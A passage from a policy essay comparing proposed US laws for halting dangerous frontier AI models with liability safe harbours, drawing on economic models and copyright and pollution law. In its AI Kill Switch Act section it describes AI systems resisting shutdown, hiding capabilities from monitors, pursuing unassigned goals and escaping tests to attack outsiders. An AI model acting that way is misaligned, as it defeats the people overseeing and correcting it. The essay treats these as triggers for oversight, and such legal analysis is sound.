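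The deadlines also put pressure on the government. Once a developer has applied for a hearing, the Secretary cannot issue a final order before ruling on the application. If the Secretary failed to rule, the provisional order would expire on 15 April, and the Secretary could not issue another against the same conduct unless the facts had materially changed.

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer all the information behind it. But the Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary picks, would judge the Secretary's own decision. No court could review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional.

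A Secretary could halt a model for 45 days on weak evidence and then let the order lapse, and no court would examine that evidence. The ban on repeating an order without new facts and the duty to inform Congress limit the damage. However, the public might not hear about the order, because the duty to publish covers only final orders, their renewals and written rescissions.

Once the order is final, the court could set it aside if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, a judge checks whether the Secretary considered the evidence and reasoned sensibly from it, but does not independently decide how dangerous the model is. An appeal would go to the federal appeals court in Washington.

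The Secretary would have to rescind an order, in whole or part, once its conditions for release were met or the imminent risk had passed. The bill does not limit the number of renewals, but each one needs a new finding based on the facts at that time, so an old demonstration of danger could not support an order indefinitely if the developer had since fixed the model.

The bill sets a penalty of up to $10 million a day for disobeying an order. That could exceed the daily revenue of a developer at the threshold for the bill's largest class, which is $5 billion over three years, or about $4.6 million a day. A company many times larger might find the fine bearable. But the bill also provides for up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully violates an order or directs someone else to, so an executive could not treat disobedience as just a business expense.

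The attorney general could ask the district court to enforce the order, and the court would have to issue an injunction if the developer had violated the order or was about to. The government would not need to prove irreparable harm, as it normally would under the four-part test from *Winter*. The developer could not argue in the enforcement suit that a final order was invalid. It would have to challenge the order separately and obey it in the meantime.

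### Modified models and other agencies

Under section 8, an order applies by default to any model made by modifying the named model's weights, whether by further training, compression or merging it with another model. If the order covered only one version, the developer could evade it by fine-tuning the weights slightly and releasing the result under a new name the next day.

The order also applies by default to any later model that learns in substantial part from the halted model's outputs, weights or internal representations. Developers use this technique, called distillation, to copy a large model's abilities into a smaller one. The rule could cover more models than the Secretary intends, since a developer may use one model's output to train a quite different model. An order against the first model could then block a harmless successor until the Secretary wrote an exception or partly rescinded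 the order.

The order binds only the developer, its affiliates and their successors, and anyone else who knows about the order and acts together with them. A cloud company that kept running the model for the developer would probably be acting together with it, but a stranger who downloaded the weights before the order and has no connection to the developer probably would not be. The Secretary can therefore halt a closed model much more completely than one whose weights are already on thousands of computers.

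The bill would also make section 8 the only power any federal official, including the president, could use to limit a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorise such a limit only if it referred expressly to section 8. A developer could sue to block an order issued on that ground under any other power, including export controls.

Oddly, an agency with a suitable statute could still restrict a model that threatened $200 million of damage, which is below the bill's threshold, but would have to let the Secretary of Commerce handle a $2 billion threat. Agencies might also describe a catastrophic danger as something else. The clause applies where catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for an action, so courts would sometimes have to decide what the government's real reason was.

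The clause restricts federal officials and does not mention private lawsuits, so a court could presumably still grant an injunction to a victim with a good claim. It does not mention state officials either, and a state power to halt a model does not fall clearly within any of the three subjects on which the bill bars state rules.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the decision to stop a model to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

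Under the proposed US AI Kill Switch Act, the company would carry out a halt order itself rather than officials doing so, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The bill would require the company to maintain the ability to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down completely. These duties would apply to companies with at least $500 million of annual revenue from systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop.

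The Secretary could issue an order only after a "covered incident" occurred. One kind involves conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage. Other kinds require no injury, such as a system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding a capability from its monitors, or pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. Any measures ordered would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

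This trigger is broader than the FRONTIER Act's in that a model that sabotaged its own shutdown could face an order before it had threatened anyone's life. It is also narrower, because a researcher's demonstration that a model could help with a devastating cyberattack would not be enough by itself if no attack had happened. In the example above, the Secretary of Homeland Security probably couldn't act until the damage had occurred.

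The definition also excludes events during structured testing, which makes sense for experiments in which researchers deliberately provoke bad behaviour. The exclusion is less clear when a model escapes from a test and attacks an outsider, because one could argue either that the test was still running or that the escape ended it.

An order under this bill would have no expiry date. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days of its issue. It could therefore reach a judge sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, but the order would continue if the company lost or never sued.

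The bill puts more emphasis on preserving evidence. A company under an order would have to keep the model's weights and operating records, tell users, as far as practicable, how the order affected them, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would verify its compliance by audit, inspection or other means. Disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, twice the penalty in the FRONTIER Act.

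One clause could weaken that penalty. It exempts violations that are trivial or result from a technical defect, if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovery. This is sensible for late paperwork, but the clause applies to the whole law, including emergency orders. A company whose shutdown mechanism failed because of a defect might therefore owe nothing, even if it took a month to repair it. Excluding emergency orders from the clause would solve the problem.

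Perez's study of past incidents offers some support for requiring companies to build ways to stop their systems. He had two language models from different laboratories classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and he resolved some of their disagreements himself. Nothing stopped the system in about 80 per cent of the incidents. In 632 of them, a way to stop the system was possible in principle but did not exist, and in 506 of those the missing element was legal or institutional authority.

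For agentic systems, which act over several steps with limited supervision, the missing element was instead technical in 30 of 35 cases. But only six of those 30 cases involved software agents, and almost all the rest involved vehicles or robots. The larger finding about legal authority also depends on Perez classifying harms such as deepfakes as legal gaps. The study supports requiring both authority and technical capacity, but it provides little evidence about frontier models.

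According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, the bill's supporters include the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) suggests the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to the cyber incident OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. The printed text is dated 13 July, so the sponsors had a draft before that disclosure.

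### Proposals that rely on a judge

Anthropic, which had to withdraw two of its own models in June 2026, wants a judge to decide whether to halt a model. It has shown members of Congress a draft bill under which the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal district judge in Washington to order a suspension. Every other federal agency would lose any power to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* carries a Reuters account of the draft, which Politico first reported on 16 October 2026.

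The draft uses the same thresholds for casualties and damage as the FRONTIER Act but covers fewer sources of danger. It includes biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, but not chemical or nuclear weapons. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department, much like the IVOs in the House bill.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no AI incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has yet caused widespread deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The power to stop a model might still have been useful so far, because it requires only a foreseeable, near-term risk of such harm. But the lack of such incidents suggests that the government would have to persuade a judge of the risk of a kind of event nobody has seen.

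ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes letting a senior official whom Congress names in the statute issue an order that takes effect immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did ask, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, but would end if the court did not rule within a fixed period.

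The official could halt development, internal use or release, require particular safety measures, or recall a model that had already caused severe harm. The court would need "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order. In American administrative law, that usually means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept a conclusion, which is less than proof that it is more likely true than false. ARI would involve a judge quickly without making the government's case very hard to prove.

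ARI hopes such orders would be rare, because developers would also have to write the conditions for stopping into their own safety frameworks. If a developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, the developer would pause until they settled it. ARI also firmly rejects safe harbours for developers. Passing an examination would create no immunity and no presumption against liability.

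California nearly adopted a state version of the court-based approach with SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction against a violation. Because a dangerous release would itself have been a violation, the court could have acted before anyone was hurt.

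None of the federal proposals was law by mid-October 2026, including the September Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models. CNA reported that Congress had yet to pass any federal AI law and was out of session until after the November midterm elections. On 5 November, Baker Botts still described Anthropic's text as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

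### Whether an agency or a court should act first

The proposals differ in how long a model could keep running while officials prepare their case and how long a developer could remain under an order before a judge considers it.

| Proposal | When the halt begins | When a court can first rule on it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | When the Secretary serves the order | After a final order, which can be 45 days later |
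| AI Kill Switch Act | As soon as practicable after the Secretary's order | Once the company petitions, within 60 days |
| ARI | As soon as the official issues the order | Once the government petitions, within 72 hours |
| Anthropic's draft | After a judge orders it | Before the halt begins |
| SB 1047 | After a judge orders it | Before the halt begins |

The arguments for letting an agency act first are speed and expertise. Software can attack many targets within hours, and officials who regularly test models should understand the evidence faster than a judge with no such experience. Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, and Moran says the aim is to keep humans in control of the technology they build, according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank,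 called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

The case for going to court first is that officials can be wrong or act for political reasons. The moratorium after Deepwater Horizon halted rigs that nobody had shown to be unsafe. Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding for its June 2026 directive. Anthropic disputed the danger but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its complaint about unexplained orders could be valid even though the company has an interest in making halts harder to obtain.

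The FRONTIER Act has protections against misuse, including written reasons, notice to Congress and the exclusivity clause. But the Secretary of Commerce is a political appointee, and the Under Secretary who gives technical advice would owe their job to the Secretary. An agency-first law would be more trustworthy if the technical adviser had some independence, or if overruling the adviser required a published explanation.

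Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another think tank, doubts that a mandatory kill switch is the right response. He told Reason that officials are "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately to solve a cyber intrusion, and far more likely to misuse it or cause new problems. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face partly supports his view, because the company's own defences stopped it before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. A shutdown order is of little use until officials know whom to send it to. It could still help with a danger that lasts for days or weeks, such as a model that remains on sale after researchers have shown the harm it can do.

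Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's requirements and then stop competing to be safer. This is a stronger objection to fixed technical standards than to emergency orders. A developer under the FRONTIER Act could not avoid a halt by showing that it had completed a checklist, because the Secretary would ask only whether the model presents the risk now.

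The difference in speed may be smaller than it seems. Federal judges can grant temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side, so a court-first law that allowed such orders need not leave a model running for weeks. The larger difference is in what the government has to prove and to whom. Anthropic's draft requires the government to persuade a judge before it can stop a model. The FRONTIER Act lets the government stop a model for up to 45 days on its own judgment, and after that a judge would mostly check its reasoning.

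ARI's 72-hour limit would give an agency enough time to stop an attack and would keep it from spending weeks defending a mistaken halt. But the government would have to assemble evidence for a court while it was still learning what the model could do. Letting the court extend the halt on preliminary evidence, then hold a fuller hearing two or three weeks later, would ease that problem. Congress could add this to section 8 without changing the bill's rules on modified models, renewal and release.

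## Whether relief from penalties and a power to halt are consistent

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would depend on a model's danger and not on its developer's conduct. The argument for combining such a power with relief for careful developers has four steps:

1. Damages and civil penalties respond to something that has already happened, either a loss or a broken rule.
2. A halt order responds to what a model may do next.
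3. Following accepted practice is good evidence that a developer was careful, but only weak evidence about a danger that the practice did not foresee.
4. So a law can excuse a developer from paying because it followed accepted practice, and still let an authority stop its model because the model is dangerous.

Firms take more care when they expect to pay penalties, so relief from penalties may make later models more dangerous and create more occasions for a halt. This does not make the two provisions contradictory, but it is the basis of the most serious objection to combining them.

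Relief from penalties is consistent with a power to halt an AI system if a statute makes danger the only test for a halt order. An ordinary injunction rests on a legal claim, which the relief may remove. The case for combining relief with a power to halt therefore depends on a separate statutory power, rather than on whatever injunctions remain available.

Courts do not treat following common practice as conclusive proof of reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. A safe harbour that makes compliance conclusive sets this rule aside. A legislature may have good reasons to do that, but its decision that the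 developer will not pay does not establish that the developer did everything reasonable.

Accepted practice is much weaker evidence about unforeseen danger. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 new models can help with a serious attack in a way that the accepted tests cover, and another 50 can help in a way that nobody has thought of. The tests detect 45 of the first 50 and none of the second. Of the 955 models that pass, 50 still have the unforeseen danger, which is 5.2 per cent, slightly more than the 5 per cent before testing.

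Researchers then report that one of these models has the unforeseen danger. If such reports appear for 80 per cent of the models that have it and, by mistake, for 2 per cent of those that don't, the chance that this report is right is about 69 per cent, compared with about 68 per cent for a model that had never taken the tests. The authority therefore learns almost nothing from the clean result about whether the model has the danger. The calculation assumes that developers who do well on the listed tests are no better at avoiding unlisted dangers. A careful company probably is somewhat better, so its record deserves a little weight.

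### Liability and regulation in economic models

A law can be consistent and still make people less safe. Economists have compared liability and regulation by how much care each induces. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

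Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turns the first three into mathematics. A firm spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would do harm *h*. Society wants the lowest total of care and expected harm, *x + p(x)h*. But a firm with assets *y* and a probability *q* of facing a suit will minimise a different sum:

*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*

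A liable firm pays for the harm it causes, up to the total value of its assets. It takes too little care if victims might not sue or if the harm could exceed those assets.

Regulation does not depend on what a firm can pay, but the regulator in Shavell's model cannot see how much harm each firm might do, so it sets one standard to suit the average firm. Relatively safe firms then spend too much on care, and unusually dangerous ones spend too little.

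Using regulation and liability together usually works better than using one alone, because the regulatory standard sets a minimum and the threat of a lawsuit pushes the more dangerous firms beyond it, so the minimum can be lower. In Shavell's numerical example, where firms could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, the best standard without liability requires $86.12 of spending on care. If firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90 per cent chance of facing a suit, the best standard falls to $70. It then affects only firms that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, since the rest choose to spend more. If assets are $60,000 and the chance of a suit is 50 per cent, liability is too weak to push any firm past the standard, so the best standard returns to $86.12 and adding liability brings no benefit.

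Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar result in a different way. Their firm can pay in full and always faces a suit, but it does not know how much care a court will later demand. Extra care reduces the firm's expected accident costs and improves its chance of winning in court. If the court's standard is fairly predictable, the firm takes more care than society needs, because a little extra care is enough to win most cases. If the standard is very unpredictable, a little extra care barely changes its chance of winning, so the firm takes too little. They give genetic engineering as an example of a technology with this uncertainty, and frontier AI today seems much the same.

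In the model in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, a regulatory minimum can correct a shortfall in care, and it should be lower than the ideal level of care as long as firms can still lose in court. In a comment with the same title, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) add that the argument needs a mild further assumption to be complete.

Both models assume that a firm can comply with regulation and still be liable. A complete safe harbour would change the result, because a developer that faced no liability once it met the listed standard would have no financial reason to exceed it. The standard itself would then have to require the full amount of care. If a legislature grants immunity for following a list of practices written as a minimum, it will therefore probably get too little care.

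Neither model includes a halt order. In both, "regulation" means a standard that firms must meet in advance, which is closer to recognised safety practices than to a halt order. A halt order shares regulation's main advantage, since it works even against a firm that could never pay for the harm. It also partly avoids the problem of the uniform standard, because the authority acts on evidence about one AI model. But it is poorly suited to adjusting how much care developers take from day to day.

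### A model worth $200 million a month

An example shows when a halt is worth its cost and when relief increases the need for one. Suppose running a model is worth $200 million a month, both to its developer and to society. The developer can pay at most $5 billion in damages, and victims always sue and win. Relief here means complete immunity from damages.

| Monthly risk | Expected harm per month | Expected damages per month | Developer's choice without relief | Developer's choice with relief | Net effect of a month's halt |
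|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of $20 billion | $400 million | $100 million | Keep running | Keep running | Gains $200 million |
| 5% chance of $6 billion | $300 million | $250 million | Stop | Keep running | Gains $100 million |
| 0.5% chance of $20 billion | $100 million | $25 million | Keep running | Keep running | Loses $100 million |

If a model has a 2 per cent chance of causing $20 billion of harm, the developer should halt it. Liability will not make it do so, because the $200 million of income from continuing exceeds the $100 million of expected damages. Relief would not change that choice, but it would cost the victims the $5 billion they could otherwise share.

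With a 5 per cent chance of a $6 billion harm, the developer would face expected damages of $250 million and would stop without an order. Relief removes that incentive, so the model keeps running unless an authority halts it. Even without relief, the developer would keep running the model if it thought that victims had less than an 80 per cent chance of winning, because its expected damages would then fall below $200 million.

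Halting the model would give up $200 million, so a halt is worthwhile only if the monthly chance of the $20 billion harm exceeds 1 per cent. At 0.5 per cent, it would be a mistake, because it would avoid only $100 million of expected harm. The size of the possible disaster is therefore not enough to justify an order. A developer facing full liability would stop voluntarily only above 4 per cent, so an authority has to deal with risks between 1 and 4 per cent. With complete relief, it has to deal with all risks above 1 per cent.

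The example is heavily simplified. Users often gain more from a model than they pay for it, so the total loss from a halt is larger than the developer's lost income. Customers might move to a rival's model, which would reduce the loss from the halt but also its benefit if the rival's model is just as dangerous. The developer in the example cares only about average returns, while real directors might stop sooner because they fear losing the company. The example also assigns a monetary value to deaths and assumes that somebody knows the probabilities.

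It also treats a halt as all or nothing. Suppose that disabling the model's hacking tools would reduce its monthly value by $20 million and cut the chance of the $20 billion harm from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent. Expected harm would fall by $80 million, so this narrow order would be worthwhile even though a full shutdown would not. An authority that can only switch a model off will sometimes have to choose between leaving the whole risk in place and losing all of the model's value.

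### Who may stop a model, and who pays

Lawyers have another way to separate the two provisions. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes who has a right from how the law protects it. Under a property rule, nobody can take the right without its owner's consent. Under a liability rule, someone can override the right by paying a price that a court or other public body sets. A right is inalienable if the law forbids its owner to sell it.

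Calabresi and Melamed use the example of a polluting factory and its neighbour. The law could let the neighbour stop the factory, or let the factory run but make it pay damages. It could also let the factory run without paying damages, so the neighbour would have to pay it to stop. Calabresi and Melamed's best-known contribution is a fourth possibility, in which the neighbour can stop the factory but has to compensate it.

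A developer that is fully liable for harm but that nobody can stop is like a factory that may operate but must pay damages. Relief from damages lets the developer operate without paying, while a power to halt means it may not operate at all above some level of danger. One legal system can easily contain both rules, since the law often protects the same thing differently in different situations. For example, a homeowner can refuse any private buyer but has to accept compensation if the government takes the house for a road.

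The law cannot leave the victims to negotiate when a model threatens millions of people, because the developer could not buy everyone's consent and the people at risk could not organise to pay the developer to stop. According to *Optional Law in Property*, many later articles dispute Calabresi and Melamed's view that property rules are more efficient when transaction costs are low, but that dispute hardly matters here because transaction costs would be prohibitive. Calabresi and Melamed suggest that a ban can be better than working out a price where the harm clearly outweighs the benefit.

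Their discussion of theft explains why relief should never cover disobedience. If a thief only had to pay back the value of what he took, anyone could force a sale by stealing, so the law adds a further penalty. A developer that could defy a halt order and pay only for the resulting harm could likewise buy its way out of the order. In the example, the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $10 million a day would total about $300 million a month, more than the $200 million the developer would earn by carrying on. A safe harbour that excused this fine because the developer had followed good practice before the order would undo the power to halt.

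### Whether relief would still be worth having

One objection is that relief from penalties means little to a developer if the government can halt its product anyway. The FRONTIER Act's fine for failing to publish a safety framework would be at most about $30 million a month for a single violation, while a halt would cost the developer in the example $200 million a month. The developer may see little point in working to avoid the fine when it could still face the larger loss.

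The threat of a halt need not weaken a developer's incentive to seek relief from penalties, because a developer that declines the relief can still face a halt. Suppose a safety programme costs $20 million a year and earns relief worth $50 million in expected damages and penalties. There is also a 5 per cent chance each year of a two-month halt, which adds an expected $20 million whether or not the developer joins. Its total expected cost is $70 million if it stays out and $40 million if it joins. The risk of a halt makes the business less attractive overall, but joining saves $30 million with or without that risk.

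The objection is stronger if joining the safe harbour makes a halt more likely. An outside auditor might find a danger that the developer would have missed and have to report it to the government. If this raised the chance of a halt from 5 to 15 per cent, joining would cost $80 million in total and the developer would stay out. Developers with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to avoid the auditor. Making audits compulsory, or requiring every developer to report serious dangers, would solve this because staying out would no longer keep the evidence from the government. A voluntary scheme would have to offer enough relief to outweigh the extra risk of discovery.

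### Stopping a developer that did nothing wrong

A developer that met every recognised standard may reasonably feel cheated if the government then shuts down its model. It spent money relying on the rules, and a halt could cost it more than any fine, even if the government calls the order "preventive".

A developer's innocence does not give it a right to expose other people to danger from its model. Those people are innocent too, and most of them have no share in the profits. Fairness is a much stronger reason to spare the developer part of the cost of stopping the model than to let the model keep running.

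Under Calabresi and Melamed's fourth rule, the public could stop the model and compensate the developer. They think this rule may suit a factory that was burning cheap coal before its wealthy neighbours moved in, and a developer that relied on the government's standards has a somewhat similar claim to compensation. If the model has a 2 per cent chance each month of causing $20 billion in harm, the expected harm is $400 million a month, so the public could compensate the developer in full, at $200 million, and still come out $200 million ahead.

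Compensation has drawbacks, though. A developer that knows the state will cover its losses has less reason to build a model that never needs to be halted. Officials might also hesitate to order a halt if the money came from their agency's budget. Calabresi and Melamed point out that a court would struggle to divide the bill among everyone who benefits, so a legislature would probably have to pay from general taxation. A narrower rule could compensate only developers that had followed recognised practice and whose models turned out not to present the danger. That would protect firms from official mistakes without insuring them against the risks of their own products, and lifting the halt quickly once a model is safe would limit the cost.

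### Regulators that trust their own certificates

A regulator that has approved a developer's practices may be slow to halt the developer's model, because the order would suggest that the approval was a mistake, and the developer's lawyers would point this out. Relief adds to this reluctance if withdrawing the approval also exposes the developer to lawsuits.

Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara on how Japan governed its nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. The system encouraged "automated decision making" and the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts, and serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance. The case shows that a complete set of compliance documents can coexist with a danger that some of the people involved would prefer not to discuss. However, the problem did not come from a safe harbour, and one case does not show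 that certification usually slows regulators down.

Refusing relief would not remove this risk, because a regulator can become attached to its standards even if they protect nobody from lawsuits. It would help more to have one body recognise safety practices and another decide on halts, with a rule that a certificate never justifies refusing to look at new evidence. The FRONTIER Act separates these jobs only partly, since the Under Secretary who sets the minimum requirements would also advise the Secretary on emergency orders. But under full separation, the officials who decide on halts would know less about how developers work.

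Insurers can also keep looking for danger after a regulator has stopped. According to Kierans and colleagues, Decker and Rauhut found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators on their overall governance, not only on minimum compliance. Insurers do this partly because they pay when a client is liable. If a safe harbour removes all of a client's liability, the insurer has much less reason to check, and the regulator's complacency matters more.

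### What the regulator does not know

The most damaging objection is that relief from penalties moves the work of preventing harm from developers, who know their models, to officials who may not. In Shavell's model, the main reason to use liability is that private parties know more about the risks than regulators do. Ball doubts that a traditional regulator could adapt quickly enough to frontier AI, which is partly why he prefers private bodies. A public authority would still need to understand the danger in time to order a halt.

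An authority that is unsure of the risk can still act sensibly if its orders are short. Suppose it thinks the monthly chance of a $20 billion harm is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 0.5 per cent. Letting the model run for a month would mean an expected net loss of $200 million if the higher figure is right, while halting it would mean a net loss of $100 million if the lower one is. A one-month halt is therefore worth $50 million on average, and the authority can use the month to test the model. If the halt continues without testing, the authority risks the same $100 million loss every month.

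Developers do not always know more than regulators. Shavell extends the model to a danger that the regulator understands and the firms underestimate, and finds that regulation then becomes more valuable. For instance, an intelligence agency may know that a hostile group is about to use a certain kind of model. If nobody could have foreseen a danger, the threat of damages could not have led the developer to fix the flaw behind it, although it might have encouraged a wider search for flaws.

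These replies defend the power to halt better than they defend relief from damages. A developer immune from damages still has little reason to buy a safeguard that is not on the list of recognised practices. A power to halt does not correct this, because if the monthly chance of the $20 billion harm is only 0.5 per cent, the right response is to make the model safer and keep it running.

Relief from civil penalties alone does much less harm, because it mainly protects a careful developer against disputes over what a vague rule required. The developer would still face damages, and would still have a reason to buy safeguards the regulator had not thought of. Shavell's *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2011) gives some support to keeping damages, since in its model the state should use liability fully and add a tax only to make up for injurers who escape suit. *The complementary role of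 liability and safety regulation* finds that combining liability and regulation may also be best where money can only partly compensate victims, as with death or serious injury.

If a legislature does grant relief from damages, the economic models suggest that, on deterrence alone, immunity is easier to justify for the largest disasters than for ordinary ones. Liability works best for harms that a developer could pay for in full, and it covers only a fraction of a catastrophe. The victims of those disasters would nonetheless have good reason to object to immunity. Ball's weaker plan instead grants immunity only for harms below a limit such as $500 million.

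That plan would leave a gap if Congress combined it with the FRONTIER Act. Suppose criminals were about to use a certified developer's model to steal $400 million without endangering anyone's life. The victims could not sue the developer, and the Secretary could not issue an emergency order because the loss would be below $1 billion. Unless another statute applied, neither the threat of damages nor a halt order would restrain the developer. Congress could close the gap by lowering the threshold for a halt or by leaving the developer liable for negligence.

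## Older laws that limit liability but keep the power to stop

Lawmakers outside AI have for decades combined liability relief with a power to stop harmful activity. Four American laws and policies protect internet companies from copyright damages, companies that report their own pollution violations from punitive fines, nuclear operators from unlimited claims, and makers of emergency medicines from almost all lawsuits. In each case, a court or an agency can still order the activity to stop.

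These examples are better evidence about whether liability relief can coexist with a power to halt than about whether relief makes firms careful. Only the pollution policy rewards anything close to recognised safety practices.

### Online copyright

A company that stores files for its users may hold thousands of infringing copies without knowing it. Section 512 of the US copyright statute, which Congress added in 1998, protects such hosts, along with companies that carry internet traffic, keep temporary copies or link to material. Under Section 512, a qualifying provider is not liable for monetary relief (damages, legal costs and any other payment) or, "except as provided in subsection (j)", for an injunction.

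A host qualifies for this protection mainly by responding to problems, and does not have to monitor its users. It must remove infringing material "expeditiously" once it learns of the infringement or receives a proper notice. It must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers, and must not profit directly from infringement it could control. A host that ignores a valid notice risks losing its protection from damages, so most removals happen without a judge.

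Subsection (j) limits what a court can order when a host still qualifies for protection. The court can make the host block access to infringing material at a particular place on its system or close a named user's account. Any other order must be the least burdensome of the equally effective options. A company that merely carries traffic can be ordered only to close a named user's account or block a specific location abroad. The court must consider the burden on the provider, the likely harm to the copyright owner and whether the order would work. The provider must have notice and a chance to appear before the court issues an order, unless the order only preserves evidence or would not materially affect the provider's network.

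The European Union has a similar rule with a clearer saving clause. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act of 2022, a host is not liable for illegal content of any kind if it did not know about it and acts quickly once it learns of it. The article still allows courts and administrative authorities to require the host to end or prevent an infringement. In Europe, an agency can therefore hold this power, which subsection (j) gives only to a court.

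The Court of Justice of the European Union applied an earlier version of these rules in *McFadden v Sony Music* (2016). Tobias McFadden ran a lighting and sound equipment business near Munich and offered free Wi-Fi without a password. Somebody used the network to share Sony's music. The court held that Sony could not claim damages from McFadden, because he had only provided the connection. But a national court could order him to prevent further infringement, for instance by making users identify themselves to get a password. The national court could not make him monitor all traffic or close the connection.

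McFadden might still have had to pay Sony's costs in obtaining the injunction, whereas section 512 would not let a court order a protected American provider to pay them. The difference is small in a dispute over a shop's Wi-Fi, but a legislature that writes "no monetary liability" into an AI law should decide whether that includes liability for the cost of getting a court to stop the model.

The most useful feature for AI is that a host must keep responding to new evidence to stay protected. Under a rule modelled on section 512, the compliant developer in the earlier example would keep its relief only if it acted promptly on the researchers' report. An audit certificate that protected it for a full year would give it no incentive to do so.

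Section 512 also protects a provider that removes material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful. An AI developer that suspends a model after a credible warning could face claims from businesses that had built products on it, and similar protection would remove one reason to hesitate. If a user objects to a removal, however, the copyright host usually keeps its protection against that user's claims only if it restores the material within 10 to 14 business days, unless the copyright owner goes to court. Automatic restoration would be reckless for a model that might help someone build a weapon, so an AI version of the rule would need an independent test instead.

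The injunction rules carry over less well to AI. A host can delete one song and leave the rest of its service running, but a developer often cannot remove one dangerous ability from a model without retraining it or blocking harmless uses. The advance notice requirement would also delay an order during a fast cyberattack. But subsection (j) is a good model for dealing with a single abusive account, since closing the account may remove the danger without interrupting anyone else's work.

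Section 512's effect on behaviour is hard to measure because most large online services grew up under it. The incentives favour removal, since a host risks damages by leaving disputed material online and very little by taking it down. American courts rarely need subsection (j), plausibly because notices usually work. European judges regularly order access providers to block piracy sites, so injunctions remain in use there despite the immunity from damages.

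### Pollution that companies report themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers companies relief from civil penalties but not from damages. It divides a penalty into a part that recovers the money a company gained by breaking the rule and a punitive "gravity-based" part that reflects how bad the conduct was. Under the EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), usually called the Audit Policy, a company that meets nine conditions pays none of the punitive part.

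The company must find the violation voluntarily, through an audit or a compliance management system rather than through monitoring that the law already requires. It must tell the EPA in writing within 21 days, and before the government or anyone else is likely to uncover the problem. It must correct the violation and repair any harm, normally within 60 days, take steps to prevent a recurrence, and cooperate with the agency. It must not have committed the same or a closely related violation at that site in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across its sites in the past five. Some kinds of violation are excluded.

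A company that found the violation by chance but meets the other eight conditions gets 75 per cent off the punitive part. Suppose it saved $40,000 by fitting a filter late, and the punitive part would be $200,000. It would owe $240,000 if an inspector found the violation, $90,000 if the company found it by chance and reported it, and $40,000 if its own audit system found it. The EPA can waive the $40,000 too, but only if it considers the company's gain insignificant. If it also waived significant gains, a company would do better to break the rule for a while and then report itself than to comply on time.

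Violations are excluded if they caused serious actual harm, "may have presented an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment, or breached the specific terms of an order or consent agreement. A company therefore gets no discount for disobeying an order to stop.

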